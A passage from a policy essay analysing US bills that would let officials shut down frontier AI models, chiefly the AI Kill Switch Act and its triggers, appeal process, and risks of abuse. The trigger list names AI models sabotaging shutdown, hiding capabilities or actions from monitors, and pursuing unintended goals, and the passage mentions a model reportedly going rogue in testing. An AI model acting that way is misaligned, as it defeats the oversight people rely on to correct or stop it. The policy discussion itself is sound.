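On its own, then, H.R. 7688 would either change little for AI companies or give presidents a new reason to declare emergencies. It would be a better restraint if Congress also passed the 30-day rule, because a president who declared an emergency to use Title I would then have to win a vote within a month. The bill has cleared a House committee but had no Senate counterpart by mid-August.

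### A shutdown power for Homeland Security

On 23 July 2026, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill would require large developers to be able to shut down their models, and would let the secretary of homeland security order them to do so. It covers models developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, and companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them.

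The secretary could issue an order after any of these incidents, if it happened outside structured testing:

- the model sabotages or interferes with a lawful shutdown instruction;
- the model conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system;
- the model does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage;
- the model pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

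The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". But under the bill's text, the incident must already have occurred, so a credible warning wouldn't be enough. The jailbreak behind the June 2026 shutdown of Anthropic's models probably wouldn't have qualified. An incident that OpenAI disclosed that same week, in which one of its systems went rogue during testing according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026), might not have qualified either.

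By contrast, the last trigger on the list, a model pursuing an unintended goal, is too easy to meet. A model can do this without hurting anyone, and current models sometimes do so in minor ways. A secretary who wanted to shut down a particular company's model might soon have a pretext, although the bill does require the response to be proportionate.

An order would have no end date. The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but it would have to obey in the meantime, and if the secretary didn't answer within five days the request would fail. It could also seek review in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days. Disobedience could cost it up to $20 million a day, far more than the DPA's $10,000 fine. The secretary would have to report each order to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline for the report and gives Congress no vote.

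Congress could easily fix some of this by letting the secretary act on a credible warning for 72 hours, then requiring a judge's approval to continue and a vote after 30 days. The sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill in January if this Congress doesn't pass it.

### Standards before the crisis

The Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic took effect within hours but set no public standard for judging which models were too dangerous. Rozenshtein thinks if the federal government is going to switch models on and off, Congress needs to set "meaningful standards and a defined process".

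Amodei had proposed something similar a few days before the letter arrived. He wrote that the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a frontier model if a third-party assessment found its risks unacceptable. He also wanted protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions", and his own company, Anthropic, had already been singled out. As its chief executive, he also has an interest in the details, because a costly approval process might keep out smaller competitors.

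To prevent favoritism, Congress could require the same test for every model above a certain capability level. Officials would have to publish the standard, give written reasons for blocking a model and explain why they hadn't blocked others with similar results. In June, that requirement would have forced the government to answer Anthropic's claim that GPT-5.5 could find the same software flaws as Fable. Some test questions would have to stay secret, so the assessors would need to be independent of both the White House and the companies. Reuters reports that six House members from both parties have proposed security audits by assessors the Commerce Department would accredit. Those assessors would be independent of the companies, but not entirely of the administration.

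Testing takes time, so officials would still need a short-term power to stop a model before the results came in. They might also ignore the new testing process and send another export-control letter. Congress could reduce that risk by making the process the only lawful way to block a model. In 1978, it similarly made two sets of laws the exclusive means of wiretapping in the United States. George W. Bush bypassed them after the 2001 attacks, so an exclusivity clause wouldn't guarantee compliance. But a president who ignored it would be in the weakest legal position under Justice Jackson's test in the steel case.

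Judges could also help by presuming that a broad emergency statute grants no new power if a more specific law already covers the subject, as Elena Chachko proposes in Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law. This "authority-matching" rule would become more useful for AI once Congress had passed a law specific to it.

| Proposal | Fast enough? | Prevents habitual renewal? | Avoids the veto problem? | Hard to evade? |
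|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30-day NEA rule | Yes | Partly | Yes | No; many laws need no declaration |
| Ackerman's rising majorities | Yes | Only if enough members object | Yes | No; Congress can pass an ordinary law |
| Gross's open lawbreaking | Yes | Yes | Yes | No; officials can act in secret |
| H.R. 7688 | Yes | No | Partly; the Act expires in 2031 | No; old emergencies may count |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Only after an incident | No; orders don't expire | No | No; other laws still apply |
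| Standards set by Congress | With a short-term stop power | If orders expire | If orders expire | Better with an exclusivity clause |

### Stopping a model and keeping it

A power to stop a model is usually less dangerous than a power to use it exclusively. An official who shuts a model down for everyone gains no new ability to spy, hack or replace staff. Millions of users notice at once, and many complain. The official also loses access, which is a good reason to end the shutdown when the danger has passed. An official who reserves the model for the government has a reason to keep that arrangement after the danger has passed, and the public may not know the arrangement exists.

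If officials block a model for the public but keep using it themselves, they have exclusive use of it. Lutnick's June letters came close to this, because the second one restored Mythos only for government-approved partners. Those partners defend critical infrastructure, which is a respectable reason to restore their access, but officials had gone from stopping a model to choosing who could use it, without any new law.

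The AI Kill Switch Act would also let the secretary suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use, including for a breach of the company's terms of service. If one hacker is misusing a model, suspending that account is much less disruptive than a full shutdown. But the secretary could also use this power to cut off a newspaper or an opposition campaign while everyone else kept access.

A shutdown can also help the government get control of the model later. Under the bill, the developer would have to preserve the weights, and officials could inspect its premises to check that it had obeyed. Investigators need the weights as evidence, but nothing in the bill expressly stops an agency from copying them during an inspection. A company losing millions of dollars a day might also offer the government special access in return for permission to reopen. And if an agency already had its own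 advanced model, a long ban on everyone else's would increase its lead.

Congress could prevent most abuse of a stop power by applying any shutdown to government agencies too, and by barring officials from copying the model's weights or accepting special access as a condition of lifting the shutdown. Defenders are the hardest case, because a hospital may need the blocked model to find flaws that an attacker is about to exploit. A narrow exception could let defenders use the model on their own systems for a fixed period, with the list of users public or at least available to both parties in Congress. Government officials would still decide who got the strongest model during a crisis.
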